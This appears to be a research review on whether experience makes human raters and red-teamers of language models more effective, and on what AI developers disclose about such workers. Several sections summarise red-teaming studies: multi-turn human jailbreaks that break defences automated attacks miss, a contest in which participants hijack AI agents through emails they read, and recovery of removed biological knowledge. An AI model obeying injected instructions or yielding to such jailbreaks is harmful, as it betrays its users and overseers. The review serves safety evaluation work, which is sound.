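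For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. A stricter calculation gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. Both figures would overstate how often experts agree on a typical pair, because the benchmark includes only clear cases.

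The researchers may also have had too little time. They worked alone for 90 minutes on each batch of 15 proposals and then discussed it for 60 minutes, which comes to ten minutes per proposal. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that this was not enough time to form a considered opinion, and the number of misreadings supports the objection. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals closer to their own specialties, since many disagreements were about how well a particular technique would work.

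No novices scored the proposals, so the study can't show whether experience raised or lowered agreement. All ten researchers came from two organisations, where they may have picked up similar opinions. The scores measure which proposals these researchers preferred, and those proposals might not have led to better research.

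## Whether experienced red-teamers find more, and more varied, failures

Developers can compare the verdicts of several raters who judge the same answer, but red-teamers search for failures that nobody has listed yet, so there is no gold label for the ones they miss. A red-teamer who finds nothing may have searched badly or tested a safe model. The model also changes as developers patch the failures that red-teamers find.

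The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of what both have missed. Suppose one red-teamer finds 20 flaws in a model, and a second, working separately, finds 15, of which 5 are also on the first list. The second person found a quarter of the first person's flaws. If they also found a quarter of all the flaws, the model has about 60:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

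A developer can estimate the total number of failures from the overlap between two red-teamers' finds, as ecologists do with fish populations, provided the two search independently. If one finds 20 failures and the other finds 15, with 5 in common, the estimate is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60, of which they have found 30. But if they learned the same tricks from the same colleagues, they might have 10 finds in common. The estimate would then fall to 30, of which they have found 25, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the search was nearly complete. Experience could therefore help each red-teamer find more while narrowing what the team covers.

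Most of the evidence below comes from actual red-teaming. It shows that red-teamers differ a lot in what they find, and that experienced teams can break defences that withstand automated attacks. But none of these studies appears to compare veterans and newcomers on the same models under the same conditions, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from experience.

### An early crowd of red-teamers

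*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of two. The 324 workers, all based in the US, made 38,961 attempts. Anthropic recruited 307 of them through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, a freelance platform, and did not know whether the workers had expertise in any subject.

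About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, an average of some 620 each, compared with about 28 for everyone else. These are counts of attempts, not successes, so they don't show that a few talented people found most of the failures. Someone can make 620 attempts because they are persistent or need the money.

To measure skill separately, Ganguli and colleagues estimated how harmful a reply each worker could typically get. They assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had, so nobody could appear skilled by choosing an easy model. Some workers were particularly effective.

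The researchers could say little about why. They had collected the data anonymously, so they could not relate workers' results to their backgrounds. Their statistical model also gave each worker a single level of effectiveness for the whole project, which couldn't show whether anyone improved. They measured harm with a reward model trained on the workers' choices of the more harmful reply, so the busiest workers probably had the most influence on what counted as success.

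Anthropic paid most workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. This rewarded speed, and some workers responded by repeatedly reusing one sentence with a word or two changed, which adds little to the range of their attempts.

The crowd also missed some kinds of attack. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to misuse the models' ability to write code, although the training data had included code. Anthropic staff, testing informally, found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the crowd's data. Staff presumably knew the models better, which may have helped them look in different places. But unlike the crowd, they weren't working for a fixed fee per set, and the crowd's instructions did not suggest trying code. The researchers thought that domain experts or a hint in the instructions might have produced the missing code attacks, and the hint would have been much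 cheaper.

### Automation, persistence and skill

Another large set of attack records comes from Crucible, a free website where people try to get past the protections of a language model, for example to make it reveal a secret. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. Some users typed every attempt by hand, while others wrote programs to make attempts for them.

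The table counts each person's work on each challenge as one case. The number of manual cases is calculated from the published totals.

| Approach | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | About 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Manual and automated | 187 | 63.1% |
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |

In the last two rows combined, people who used any automation solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases. Mulla and colleagues say automation was rare, used by 5.2% of users, but that figure matches the share of cases that involved automation (347 of about 6,630).

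Automating the easier challenges does not seem to explain the gap. Weighting the manual success rate on each challenge by how often people automated that challenge gives an average of about 48%, almost the same as before weighting.

Persistence probably explains much of the difference in success between automated and manual sessions. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual sessions averaged 8. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, 8 attempts would succeed at least once about 8% of the time and 472 attempts about 99% of the time, even with no difference in skill. The sorting method strengthened the link between automation and the number of attempts, because the researchers first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 attempts as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual.

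Skill may explain some of the rest. People who can write a program to attack a model are probably more technical than those who can't, and might have done better by hand too. The data don't record users' experience, so the effect of their skill can't be separated from the effect of the program.

The manual group also includes many people who made few attempts. Half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer, and 41.1% never solved anything. Someone who gave up after a few messages counts as a manual failure, while someone who failed by hand and then succeeded by writing a program counts as an automated success.

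Manual solutions were about five times as fast as automated ones in the median case. Human intuition might explain the gap, but it could also arise because, as Mulla and colleagues point out, people who can solve a challenge by hand in a few minutes have no reason to automate it.

Some Crucible users return to new challenges, but the median user tried only two. Those who went on to a tenth were probably better or keener than the rest from the start, so their later success would be poor evidence of the effect of practice.

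### Experienced red-teamers against automated attacks

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a 2024 study by Li, Han and colleagues from the data company Scale AI, is the best-known demonstration of what experienced red-teamers can do. The researchers tested four defences designed to stop a small language model from complying with harmful requests. Nearly all of the red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. They tried to obtain 240 kinds of harmful reply from each defended model, and the researchers compared their success with six automated methods' success on the same task.

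| Defence | Experienced red-teamers | Six automated methods combined | Best single automated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

(The automated results for CYGNET come from an earlier paper on that defence, so they are less comparable.)

Automated tests suggested that CYGNET was the strongest of these defences, but people broke it more often than RR. A developer therefore can't assume that a defence will stop people just because it stops automated attacks.

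The study provides much less evidence about experience. The automated methods attacked in a single turn, while the red-teamers had many turns and could adjust to the model's responses, which a beginner could also do. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two sets of results. The study had no group of beginners, so we can't tell whether the red-teamers' experience added forty percentage points or none.

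The percentages also describe a team's success, not one person's. Each red-teamer had up to 30 minutes, and up to three people could try the same task independently. If two people each have an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of them will succeed 75% of the time. A developer who hires a single veteran should therefore expect a lower success rate than these figures.

Successful attempts took an average of 12.6 minutes against DERTA and up to 17.3 minutes against LAT, the highest average. These averages leave out failed attempts, so they can't show which defence delayed red-teamers longest. A useful measure of skill would record each person's time to first success and count those who never succeeded.

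Domain expertise may have mattered more in a second test. Li and colleagues took a model that developers had tried to strip of dangerous biological knowledge and asked the red-teamers to recover answers to 43 questions. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit and let them choose which questions to work on.

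In 240 hours, the team recovered answers to 51.2% of the questions, compared with 25.6% for the six automated methods combined. Successful attempts averaged 20.5 minutes, which suggests that most of the 240 hours went to failed attempts. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers may need experience in the subject to recover highly technical knowledge. That is plausible, since someone who doesn't know the answer may not know what to ask next or recognise a correct reply. But this test also used a different defence and different questions, and no biologists took part for comparison.

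### What competitions reveal

Organisers of public competitions mostly use them to compare models and attacks, and provide much less information about the participants. With more of that information, competitions should be a good source of evidence on experience, because they attract hundreds of people with very different backgrounds.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a three-week contest run with AI companies and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants tried to hijack AI agents through material the agents read, such as emails, without the agent's reply revealing the attack. They made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Dziemian and colleagues say a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

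Counting successful attacks can mislead because many of them may exploit the same weakness. The researchers looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three different scenarios. The largest group had 63 attacks, all submitted by one participant. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Finding such an unusually broad weakness can reasonably be called skill, but the 63 successes reveal roughly one weakness, while 63 unrelated attacks might reveal dozens. Three of the other four groups also came from a single person each.

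The value of a success depends on the target too. Participants succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on the most vulnerable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.5% on the most resistant, Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers retried 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten one of the weaker models, Qwen3 VL 235B, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A red-teamer who takes on the hardest target will have a poor success rate but may produce the most useful finds. (The organisers hid the models' names, which made it harder to pick an easy one deliberately.)

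For each model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts over the whole contest. Quick learning might have raised the success rate, but the totals can't show whether individuals improved, because they combine all participants, who could switch between models and scenarios whenever they liked. Skilled participants may have moved to harder scenarios as they improved, which would keep the overall rate steady. Following individuals on a fixed set of targets would show whether they improved.

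Whether a contest can reveal skill also depends on its difficulty. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest held in September 2025, with 217 active participants and 11 challenges. About 98% completed the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last one. The introductory challenge could therefore hardly distinguish veterans from beginners, though the last one might if the organisers also recorded participants' experience.

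Some organisers ask about experience. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), most of the 405 people Anthropic invited to attack new safeguards had jailbroken models before, and some were full-time bug-bounty hunters, who are paid to report security flaws. Applicants described their own experience, and not everyone invited took part. This shows whom Anthropic wanted to recruit, but not whether the full-time hunters did better than the hobbyists.

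The clearest link between expertise and results comes from a related field, cybersecurity. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared people's scores in a hacking contest with their self-reported expertise. Those who rated themselves highly in both AI and hacking contests generally scored highest. Among those who reported expertise in AI but not in hacking contests, 91% completed more than one challenge, compared with 15% of those with expertise in neither.

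That pattern suggests that familiarity with AI can make up for much of the missing experience with the task. However, people who know a lot about AI may also be better programmers, and some may have rated themselves highly because they usually do well. The contest also tested hacking with AI's help, and making a model misbehave may take different skills.

Organisers can also create experienced teams by selection. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public exercise in autumn 2024, run with the US standards agency NIST, that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. The organisers drew the red-teamers for a second, in-person exercise that October from the 30 highest scorers in the first.

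This is a sensible way to staff an exercise, but selection and luck make the second team's results useless for measuring the effect of experience, as they do with raters admitted by an entry test. The two exercises also tested different systems, so even the same person's two scores would not be comparable.

### Whether veterans cover more ground

A team can find many failures without finding many kinds. Suppose a model has ten kinds of flaw. Five veterans who trained together all find the same six, while five newcomers each find two at random. Together, the newcomers find 6.7 kinds on average (10 × (1 − 0.8⁵)), slightly more than the veterans' six, even though each veteran finds three times as many as each newcomer.

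Experienced red-teamers' attacks won't overlap completely, but some evidence suggests that experts concentrate on familiar methods. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared attacks put together by domain experts with attacks that a program assembled at random from the same techniques. The experts' attacks worked more often on every model, and their advantage was typically largest where safeguards were weakest against the random attacks.

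On the two most vulnerable models, the experts and the random search did well and badly in almost the same subject areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and subject. The experts relied on a small set of techniques that worked, while the random search also tried many that didn't. The experts' knowledge made them more efficient, but it did not uncover a different kind of weakness. The test may underestimate the experts because it limited them to the same techniques as the random search, and an expert's most valuable contribution could be a new technique.

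Range is also easy to overlook because few researchers measure it. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that 66 reported a success rate, while only 11 assessed how varied the attacks were. If a developer pays or promotes red-teamers based on success rate, experienced red-teamers have little reason to spend time on approaches that will probably fail.

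### Steering the search with instructions

Developers can influence what red-teamers find without changing who they hire. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 227 red-teamers hold 8,360 conversations with a Google model. A program generated instructions for each person that specified which safety rule to make the model break, how aggressively to try, what sort of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which group to target. Red-teamers chose the topic within those limits.

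The researchers then sorted a sample of the conversations into 20 topics, along with samples from the Anthropic project and from conversations in which real users had reported bad behaviour by a model. The shares below are calculated from their counts:

| Topic | Anthropic's crowd | STAR | Reports from real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias and racism | 6% | 42% | 4% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 1% | 30% |
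| Software and image analysis | Under 0.1% | 0% | 13% |
| The three largest topics in each sample | 52% | 56% | 55% |

The instructions clearly succeeded in directing people. STAR concentrated on bias because the researchers had asked for it, and within that area it covered the intended combinations of race and gender fairly evenly, except for a few groups for which the researchers could not recruit enough people.

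The last row suggests that STAR covered the range of possible failures about as unevenly as the earlier crowd did, though Weidinger and colleagues judged from a plot of the conversations that its coverage was comparably broad. Neither project spent much time on the advice and software problems that made up over two fifths of the users' reports. Users may report an unhelpful answer that isn't dangerous, so a red team needn't copy their priorities. But experience wouldn't help red-teamers find failures in areas they hadn't been asked to examine.

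Small differences in how instructions are worded may matter as well. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) produced 45 versions of instructions from five real exercises with human red-teamers, including the Anthropic project and a large public competition. They gave every version to the same AI attacker, which made a total of 22,500 attacks on five models.

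The attacker succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. It also did better with very general or very specific descriptions of the risk than with descriptions in between, and better with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones. These results may not carry over to people, who can ask questions and ignore advice. But if they do, a veteran and a newcomer with equal skill could get different results because their instructions differed. Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and found that instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Comparing success rates across projects is therefore a poor way to estimate the effect of experience.

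Choices about what to test depend partly on professional background. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets. Their disciplines influenced whether they saw red-teaming as open-ended exploration or as a classification problem. Some wrote new prompts, while others adapted existing datasets or drew on conversations with real people.

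Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook who was using a model, in what setting and in what kind of conversation. Some failures emerge only over many turns, or in other languages and cultures, so a dataset of single English prompts would not reveal them. The interviews suggest that ten experienced people from one discipline could share a blind spot that an eleventh from the same field would not remove, though interviews can't show how many failures each discipline finds. Reusing a dataset has a similar effect, because the new team inherits the earlier team's choices.

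### Personal knowledge of a harm

Members of a group that others often insult or stereotype may know more about those insults and stereotypes than outsiders do. *STAR* treats this knowledge as expertise and tested it in two roles. Group members carried out half of the attacks that targeted their group, and outsiders carried out the other half. Both also rated whether the model had broken a rule in conversations.

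Group members were not significantly more successful as attackers. They did judge the results differently, though mainly for hate speech:

| Rule | Members who said the model broke it | Outsiders who said the model broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

The difference for stereotypes could easily be chance. Members more often objected to indirect references to their group and to supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive statement. Neither set of judgements is a gold label, so the table can't show which group was more accurate. But it suggests that relevant personal knowledge has more effect on recognising this kind of failure than on provoking it.

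One reason may be that the instructions already told outsiders which group to target. Members might have had a greater advantage if they had been free to choose what to look for. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports that 20 people from stereotyped groups succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts, in sessions of about 45 minutes. This shows that such people can find failures quickly, but the success rate alone doesn't show whether their background helped. The participants also found the work demanding, and several effort and frustration scores were high enough to concern anyone planning to keep the same people on it for months.

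### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Every comparison of red-teamers depends on how someone judges success. In the Anthropic project, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers grade each of 1,000 attempts on the same five-point scale the red-teamer had used. Agreement among the four, corrected for chance, was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the red-teamer's grade.

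Some of the crowd's attempts asked for technical instructions, such as how to make a weapon or an illegal drug. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether the workers could tell a dangerous answer from nonsense. A red-teamer without the relevant expertise could record a success after getting useless instructions, or fail to recognize dangerous ones.

Wan and colleagues ran into the same limit while labelling 1,040 responses for their study. They note that someone who can program can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. One researcher assigned all the labels after writing guidelines based on a trial run, but even clear guidelines can't supply knowledge the labeller lacks.

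Wan and colleagues then compared these labels with the verdicts of eight commonly used automated evaluators. All eight agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled as successful attacks. One of them, OpenAI's moderation tool, missed 35 of the 48 successes and wrongly flagged 45 other responses, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs.

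Trained people may agree much better when they work from a detailed standard. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), nine reviewers graded the same 40 responses to attacks. They gave each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gave. For most types of harm, a response counted as unsafe if it scored 2 on either. Reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 for acceptability and 0.63 for practical help.

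The final verdict can be more reliable than the scores behind it because, under the rule, some disagreements about scores don't change the verdict. Suppose one reviewer gives a response 2 for acceptability and 0 for help, while another gives it 0 and 2. Both call it unsafe, though they completely disagree about why. Reviewers could also disagree about whether a score should be 0 or 1 without affecting the verdict. The verdict is therefore reliable enough for counting successes, but less so for judging severity, which depends heavily on how much practical help the model gave. The biological and chemical defence experts who scored scenarios for Anthropic also disagreed about how much the model had helped.

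Forty responses are also a small sample, and the reviewers' experience did not vary in a way that could show whether it helped. After this check, one person graded the other 819 responses. Maple and colleagues used the full set to choose an automated evaluator. The best candidate missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe.

Those error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If the evaluator flagged 37.9% of safe responses there, it would flag at least that share of all responses, even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 18.65% of responses to attacks. The responses used to test the evaluator were probably much harder to judge than most.

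On responses that hard, the evaluator's errors could hide much of the benefit of experience. If veterans really succeed in 20% of attempts and newcomers in 10%, then at the published error rates the evaluator would report 47.0% and 42.5%, shrinking the veterans' lead from ten points to 4.5. If veterans also tend to find subtler failures, which an evaluator is more likely to miss, their lead could disappear. A developer who wants to know whether its veterans are worth their pay would first need people with the right expertise to do the grading.

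## What AI developers record and publish about the people who supply the data

AI companies and their contractors probably hold much of the data needed to find out whether experience helps. A platform that pays raters by the item or the hour has to record who did what and when, so it can work out how long each rater has been doing the work. If managers also mix items with known answers into the queue, they can calculate each rater's accuracy.

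A developer may keep such records without using them, or use them without publishing anything about them. Suppose a rater has finished 5,000 comparisons and got 82% of the check items right. The developer may have stored both figures, one of them or neither. It may use them to decide who gets the hard items, or to give this rater's labels more weight in training. Outsiders usually see only what the developer publishes, so if a document leaves out tenure, they can conclude very little about whether anyone measures it.

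The evidence below comes from developers' documents about oversight data, an audit of such documents, and a large review of academic papers, many of which describe other kinds of annotation.

### What the early papers disclosed

Chalkidis asked the same ten questions of the public documents for six model families from five companies, released between 2022 and 2025. One question was how the developer hired, selected and prepared its raters. The answers were as follows:

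| Model family | Early documents | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 40 contractors, hired through Upwork or Scale AI and screened partly for agreement with OpenAI's researchers | Nothing further |
| Claude (Anthropic) | US crowdworkers, chosen for how much work they did | A list of tasks, and a statement that data work platforms manage the workers |
| Llama (Meta) | A series of tests, perhaps only for people who wrote sample answers | Nothing further |
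| Gemini (Google) | Attention to diversity in some projects, and a reference to company standards | Nothing further |
| Gemma (Google) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Nothing | Nothing |

To screen applicants for its InstructGPT project, OpenAI compared their rankings and sensitive-content flags with those of its researchers. It therefore recorded a kind of accuracy score for each applicant and used the score in hiring. Its 2020 summarisation project also relied on close agreement between raters and researchers.

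In 2022, Anthropic did nearly the opposite. It started mainly with Mechanical Turk workers who held "master" status, which Amazon grants on the basis of past work, and picked the most prolific. It therefore selected people by something close to tenure, without a direct measure of label quality. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic hoped that loose criteria would bring in diverse opinions.

The two rules can favour different people. If one rater has done 5,000 comparisons and agrees with the researchers 60% of the time, and another has done 300 and agrees 75% of the time, Anthropic's rule favours the first and OpenAI's favours the second. Neither rule measures whether a rater has improved. To measure that, a developer would have to keep recording both figures for as long as the rater stayed.

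Both companies also published their raters' gender, age and education. Three quarters of OpenAI's raters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Chalkidis reports no comparable figures on how long the raters had been doing the work.

Even a full list of dates and scores might have been hard to interpret. OpenAI kept revising its guidelines during the project and released the final version. Someone hired at the start would have worked under several versions, and a fall in that person's agreement could simply mean the rules had changed.

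The audit is a working paper by one person, who may have missed details in the appendices of documents that can run to 100 pages. It also leaves out Mistral, a French developer, because Mistral's documents barely discuss how it aligned its models. If other omitted companies are similar, the table makes the industry look more open than it is.

### Recent system cards

Chalkidis also graded the answers from 0 for no information to 4 for a complete account. Only the GPT, Claude and Llama families had provided high-quality information in early projects, and all three later disclosed much less or stopped. Reporting clearly declined, but Xu and colleagues slightly overstate the audit's findings when they say that major developers virtually stopped reporting on raters' backgrounds and training after 2022, since Meta described its tests in July 2023.

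Cards from September 2026 continue the pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, but its section on crowd workers is only two sentences. The first lists their tasks. In the second, Anthropic promises to work only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow the wellness standards in its procurement contracts. The section doesn't cover tenure, training or accuracy. Contracts that set wellness standards could also require platforms to keep and share records of workers' experience.

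The same card gives more detail about specialists, such as the fields of the biologists who planned a defence against a crop disease.

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training doesn't mention raters. The safety overview refers to difficult requests from human red-teaming but doesn't describe the red-teamers. The card gives more detail about the history of the automated attackers. In one set of jailbreak tests, half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This matters because a model may resist an attacker it has trained against but fail against a new one. For the same reason, it would help to know whether the human red-teamers had attacked earlier models, and whether OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on their attacks.

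Google's documents leave open the even more basic question of who supplied the data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists "human-preference data" among the material used after initial training, which could cover the choices of hired specialists, crowdworkers or ordinary users. Google DeepMind could add this information to its model cards, of which its *Model cards* page lists more than 50.

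Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models grades AI developers on openness, and one of its questions is which methods they use to acquire data, including having people create or annotate it. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* marks this question "Not disclosed". The graders objected that Google had not answered in the categories provided and that its use of "for example" left it unclear whether its list was complete. Even a perfect answer would have shown only that people were involved, so an index that aims to reveal their experience would need to ask about it directly.

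Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, which covers an image generator released in 2025, describes its red-teamers in a little more detail. They were a mix of specialist internal teams and "recruited internal participants", presumably other employees. Counting the failures that each group found per hour, and the number of different kinds of failure, would give a rough test of what specialists add, which is close to the comparison that red-teaming research lacks. Google may well have these figures.

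Companies sometimes disclose more in research papers. OpenAI reported its reviewers' median Python experience in a study of AI code critics, and Scale AI reported how many leading models its red-teamers had already tested. But each figure describes a group at one moment, and neither study compared more experienced members with less experienced ones.

### Why developers stopped describing raters

Chalkidis doesn't rule out the obvious explanation, secrecy, but gives more weight to three others. Developers now write mainly about reasoning and new abilities. They may think their methods of collecting human feedback have changed too little to describe again. AI feedback has also replaced much human feedback.

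The last explanation can't fully explain Anthropic's silence, because the company still engages people for preference selection and adversarial testing. A developer with nothing new to report could also say in one sentence that its methods were unchanged. The secrecy therefore seems more likely to be significant than the audit suggests, although developers could also be silent out of habit.

All of these explanations are consistent with companies still keeping records. If anything, companies now have more reason to keep them, because a careless specialist wastes much more money than a careless crowdworker.

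### From general raters to specialists

Hiring decisions provide some indirect evidence of what developers believe. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had laid off about a third of its data annotation team, at least 500 people. The company was cutting back on general "AI tutors" and planned to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. The high pay on specialist platforms suggests that other companies have made similar choices.

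These decisions show that companies expect domain expertise to improve the data, but they aren't evidence that it does. A company also can't easily find out by comparing its data from before and after it replaces generalists with specialists. The company loses the generalists' rating experience, the specialists are new to rating, and the tasks probably become harder. Quality could therefore rise even if losing experienced raters hurt it, or fall even if subject knowledge helped.

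A change on this scale also shows why turnover matters. Chalkidis's ten questions don't include it, and the sections on data and crowd workers in the September 2026 cards give no figures. Yet turnover limits how much experience a workforce can have. Suppose a fixed share of raters leaves each month, whatever their tenure:

| Share leaving each month | Average stay | Share of recruits still there after a year |
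|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 months | 54% |
| 10% | 10 months | 28% |
| 30% | 3.3 months | 1.4% |

If 30% of raters left each month, almost none would reach a second year, so it would hardly matter whether raters improve in that year. The developer would do better to spend its money on the first week of training. If only 5% left each month, a small improvement with tenure could be worth paying for. Projects that stop without warning, like the one Katya lost after two days, probably raise turnover, though people may move to another project on the same platform and keep some of what they have learned.

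The use of contractors may also leave records of workers' experience and evidence of label quality with different companies. According to Anthropic's card for Claude 3, as Chalkidis quotes it, data work platforms are responsible for engaging and managing the workers. A platform that does this knows how long each person has worked for it, but the developer may be better placed to discover which labels were bad, because it sees the results of training a model on them. Unless one shares its information with the other, nobody can connect tenure with quality. A platform's own records will also understate the experience of anyone who rates for its competitors.

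A contractor can check the quality of its data without tracking how well each worker performs. On the Mercor project described in the Chinese report, other workers reviewed each expert's tasks. The company could have used those reviews to keep a running score for each expert, or only to send bad tasks back for correction.

### What academic papers report

Academic researchers have fewer commercial reasons for secrecy, but they leave out much of the same information. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined papers that major venues in computational linguistics published between 2018 and 2025. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. These are the shares of tasks for which the papers reported each detail:

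| Detail | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines made available | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Papers reported training for only about 500 of the 2,667 tasks. For the rest, a reader can't tell whether an "expert" had a week of supervised practice or none. The figure for expertise may also overstate how much the papers disclose, since Kunilovskaya and colleagues note that authors often describe their annotators only in broad terms.

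The extraction was about as reliable as human coding. On 72 tasks that people had labelled and then discussed until they agreed, Gemini matched the final answers 79.9% of the time, while two people working separately matched each other 79.2% of the time. Expertise was one of the harder details for people to code, so the 86.5% figure for it is less certain than some of the others. But it would take very many errors to produce the whole gap of 68 percentage points between expertise and training. The sample favours papers that mention annotation prominently, so reporting in the field as a whole may be worse.

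Papers that used people to evaluate models left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often than papers that created datasets. This gap matters for AI oversight because judging model output is the closest of these tasks to a preference rater's job. One likely reason for it is that when a dataset is the main product, researchers expect others to inspect how they made it, whereas an evaluation may take up half a page at the end of a paper about a model.

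A reporting requirement didn't obviously help. In 2022 the field's main association introduced a checklist that asks authors about annotation, among other things. Kunilovskaya and colleagues calculated the share of applicable details that each paper reported for a task. This share had been rising since 2018, but it didn't jump substantially when the checklist arrived, and it rose more slowly afterwards. The growing number of model evaluations can't fully explain the slowdown, because reporting levelled off for datasets too. The data don't show whether reporting would have stalled altogether without the checklist, or whether the early improvements were just easier to make.

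Kunilovskaya and colleagues don't treat a missing detail as proof that the researchers skipped the step, and the same caution applies to companies. Their figures also can't be used to estimate what developers record or publish, because a university team with six annotators and a company with thousands have different reasons for keeping records and for not publishing them.

### A minimal record

Kunilovskaya and colleagues want every paper to report details such as recruitment, training, language proficiency, expertise, pay and quality control. They don't list tenure, although they also ask for anything else relevant to the task. A paper could comply by stating that 20 lawyers rated 3,000 answers after two hours of training. That would be a useful description of the group, but it wouldn't show whether the lawyers improved as they worked.

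Xu and colleagues ask developers to release each rater's labels separately. They point to HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, which at first contained only average scores and now includes the individual ones. To study experience, researchers also need to know which labels came from the same person, and in what order.

The following would be enough to study most kinds of experience among raters:

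| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A random code for each rater, kept for the whole project | Comparing the same person's early and late work |
| The date of each judgement, and how many the rater had already made | Measuring tenure, and spotting changes that affect everyone at once |
| Hours of training, and the date of each correction | Separating practice from instruction and feedback |
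| Relevant qualifications and prior use of AI models, in broad categories | Comparing domain expertise and familiarity with AI output |
| The versions of the model and the guidelines | Detecting changes in the task |
| How the developer assigned the item | Checking whether veterans got harder items |
| Misses and false alarms on check items, and who wrote the gold labels | Measuring accuracy |
| The date and reason for leaving | Checking for attrition |

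A payment system and an ordinary task queue should already contain several of these. The assignment rule is probably the easiest to forget, because it may exist only as a manager's habit of giving difficult items to people she trusts. A developer that gives some raters' labels more weight in training should also record the weighting rule.

Red-teaming records should also include failed attempts and the time spent on each, since researchers can't calculate a success rate from successes alone. They should list the kind of model failure each successful attempt revealed, so that researchers can measure the range of failures found. They should also include the grader's field of expertise.

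### Privacy and commercial objections

Privacy is a serious reason not to publish everything. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that researchers shouldn't respond to calls for more demographic detail by collecting sensitive information that is unnecessary or unsafe. People in small groups are especially easy to identify. OpenAI reported that 5% of its InstructGPT raters identified as non-binary or another gender, which in a group of 40 is two people at most. Publishing their country and age band as well could let a colleague recognise them.

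Replacing names with codes doesn't fully hide raters' identities. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a program could usually recognise people from answers they had explained in writing. Someone with samples of a rater's writing might likewise match them to a code and so find that rater's accuracy scores. A developer that wants to publish accuracy scores should therefore leave out written explanations.

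But a study of tenure needs only a code for each worker, a count of the tasks they have done and a score for the quality of their work, not their gender, age or politics. Complete anonymity goes too far, however. In Anthropic's first large red-teaming project, it kept the researchers from relating workers' results to their backgrounds. A few broad questions about expertise, asked with consent, would have helped without identifying anybody.

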